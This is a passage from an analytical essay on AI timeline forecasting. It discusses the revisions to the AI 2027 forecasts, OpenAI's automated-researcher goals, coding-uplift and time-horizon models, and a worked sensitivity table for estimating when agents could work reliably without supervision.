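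The record only partly supports the popular rule of thumb that forecasters predict capability too late and deployment too early. The coding forecasts for 2025 were too early, while forecasts of sales were too low. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, whereas AI 2027 had projected $18 billion, and survey respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Customers bought far more AI than forecasters expected, but they still checked its work. Forecasts that AI would work without a person, such as Musk's for cars and Hinton's for radiology, were consistently too early.

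Even that pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Full autonomy hasn't happened yet, so we already know that a forecast of 2025 was too early, but we can't know that a forecast of 2060 is too late unless full autonomy arrives before then. If agents reach it in 2029, many forecasts will have been decades too late, but none of those errors can be counted today. Benchmark forecasts don't have this problem, because the actual score in June 2022 could be either higher or lower than forecast.

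### AI 2027 and its revisions

In AI 2027, AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasters disagreed about timing from the start. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others did.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the estimate was 70–90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At these rates, events take 1.1 to 1.5 times as long as in the scenario. They happen later than the scenario predicted, but much closer to its timeline than to FutureSearch's estimate.

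Meanwhile, the forecasters kept changing their dates. They mostly forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

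The forecast dates then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, as he now estimates, the lower requirement alone brings his date forward by about six months.

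In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast again. They calculate that METR's figures imply AI was progressing 1.7 times faster than it otherwise would. In August, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. In 2025 they had moved their forecast later, partly because they expected little acceleration of this kind. If METR is right, that revision was in the wrong direction.

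Their new date, 2027, is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such an AI could still need supervision. A company might prefer thousands of error-prone AI researchers to a hundred excellent human ones, and still do better using both together.

One of their supporting estimates resembles a ladder forecast. Anthropic had published a graph of the share of its research work at each of several automation levels, and extending those trends gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. This method is sounder than counting levels because the share of work at each level is measured, but it still assumes that the last tasks will be automated about as smoothly as the earlier ones. Other simple methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

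Eleven days later, Naam criticized such forecasts for overstating what AI could do in real jobs, but called some of the group's past predictions "stunningly accurate". The two positions don't directly conflict, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Naam looked at real work. Forecasters have to decide how much progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to real work. The group has moved its forecast dates by years in both directions within twelve months, but these revisions haven't settled that question.

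### OpenAI's research intern

Altman announced OpenAI's goals for automated research in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The first was to have an AI research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI says it has reached that goal. The second is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. The definition specifies no success rate, limit on interventions or cost, so a system that finishes such tasks half the time with frequent help might qualify. OpenAI also judged for itself whether its system had this capability.

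OpenAI's definition of the researcher is looser but more demanding: a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI behave as intended), leading to repeated improvements. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that work indefinitely and coherently, as people do. A lab has to identify which problems are worth studying and drop those that aren't yielding results, whereas an intern can wait to be given a clear task.

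Reaching the first goal is therefore modest evidence about the second. It shows that OpenAI could roughly predict, 11 months ahead, how capable its systems would become on defined tasks. It is much weaker evidence about systems choosing the tasks themselves, because people still set the company's research priorities.

OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would pick GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. However, interns also work under close supervision.

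OpenAI allowed 11 months for the intern and another 18 for the researcher, so it didn't assume equal steps. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in those 18 months, stretching a one-week horizon to about 32 weeks. But that growth would only just cancel the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work, so by March 2028 agents would do in real jobs what benchmarks suggest they can do now.

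Even if OpenAI succeeds in building an automated researcher in March 2028, that wouldn't be full autonomy, because OpenAI says the system would "work under human supervision". A forecaster who treats it as the highest autonomy level would be predicting a date for something OpenAI hasn't promised.

### Replacing levels with measurements

Forecasters can avoid levels by choosing a quantity they can measure, estimating how fast it is growing, and deciding what value would be enough. The AI Futures Model first did this with time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

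One reason for doubt, according to Cotra, is that most year-long tasks are bundles of shorter ones. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others doing the pieces. Measured horizons would then rise sharply. Cotra thinks this approach probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

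In August the group added two other measures, company revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. It gives uplift the most weight. In the simple version, the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift is 2 now, that an Automated Coder requires 20, and that the doubling time is five months. The uplift above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The exact threshold is unknown, but this matters little because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift matters more. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. METR's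 lowest estimate, 1.04, would delay it to about the spring of 2030, though METR thinks its study understated the effect.

Uplift has the advantage of counting the time people lose to an agent's mistakes. But it measures how useful agents are to programmers who supervise them, and a tool can make its user 20 times faster without being safe to run unsupervised.

The full AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing just one, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa built a version with eight parameters and no time horizons, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its main quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so their work goes faster by a factor of:

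speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI does half the tasks, people finish the whole job twice as fast, and if it does 99%, they finish 100 times as fast. The share of tasks AI can do rises along a logistic curve with "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, and in the median simulation the share passes 99% in 2032.

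With Kwa's middle estimate for the steepness of the curve, going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about 900 times as much effective compute. That is roughly 2.7 years at the growth rate Kwa assumed for early 2026, about 13-fold a year, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as long again. Each nine therefore takes about the same effort, as Karpathy said of driving. Automation shortens the wait by speeding up the research.

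The model assumes that AI never does 100% of research work, but it still projects that AI will multiply research output at least several hundredfold by 2035. AI could therefore transform research long before it works without people, which is one reason the date when it reaches the highest autonomy level may matter less than it seems. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from what he calls educated guesses, and he thinks it probably can't be tested against past data because AI did so little research before 2025. The model may also underestimate the pace of progress. If Anthropic's staff really were 12 times faster by October, the model's formula implies that AI was already doing 92% of their work.

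A forecast about supervision needs a narrower question, one that fixes the domain, the success rate, the permitted interventions and the cost. For example:

*By the end of 2028, will an agent complete at least 297 of 300 randomly chosen requests to fix faults in training runs, each of which would take a skilled engineer four to eight hours, with no help after the request and for less than the engineer's pay?*

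Each condition rules out an easy way to declare success. Choosing tasks at random stops the company from picking ones that suit the agent, and banning help separates the agent's work from its supervisor's. The cost limit is there because repeated attempts can make agents more reliable but also more expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August, at the prices outside customers pay, and that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day.

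The question should also specify what happens if the measurement fails. Cotra's January forecast included a number and a date, but METR no longer had tasks hard enough to grade it precisely.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when agents will finish week-long tasks in a real workplace 99% of the time. The inputs below are illustrative. An agent that does such tasks half the time on a benchmark needs 7.7 doublings of its time horizon to do them 99% of the time. Making up a 33-fold workplace discount takes another 5:

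7.7 + 5 = 12.7 doublings

At 3.6 months each, that takes about 3.8 years from December 2026, until the autumn of 2030. At seven months each, it takes 7.4 years, until the spring of 2034.

Adding the two numbers assumes that the discount Naam measured at 80% success also holds at 99%. As a check, the curve through OpenAI's own October success rates gives a 99% horizon of only about eight seconds on real work. Getting from there to 40 hours takes 14.2 doublings, which would take 4.2 years at the faster pace and 8.3 at the slower one, not far from the first answer.

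The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a doubling every 3.6 months | 12.7 | 3.8 years |
| 90% success is enough | 8.7 | 2.6 years |
| The workplace discount is only fourfold | 9.7 | 2.9 years |
| The job needs 99.9% success | 16.5 | 5 years |
| Tasks take a working year instead of a week | 18.3 | 5.5 years |
| The pace of progress doubles every year | 12.7 | 1.9 years |
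| Horizons double every 7 months | 12.7 | 7.4 years |
| Horizons double every 19 months, like OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work | 12.7 | 20 years |

The speed of doubling affects the forecast most. Cutting the discount from 33-fold to fourfold shortens the forecast by less than a year, while plausible changes in speed move it from under 2 years to 20. The 20-year figure rests on a few rounded percentages from one company, so it deserves little weight as a date, but there are other reasons to doubt the measured speed. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon had stayed close to the earlier trend while its 50% horizon jumped, and some suspected that measurement noise had inflated the jump.

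The doublings may also not be equally hard. A 12-minute horizon with a 33-fold discount is about 22 seconds, so reaching 40 hours means passing through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were barely harder for AI. The 3.9 doublings in that range might therefore happen quickly. If they took no time at all, the wait would fall from 3.8 years to 2.6. But a small error in the average doubling time can cancel that reduction, because each month added to the doubling time adds more than a year to the forecast.
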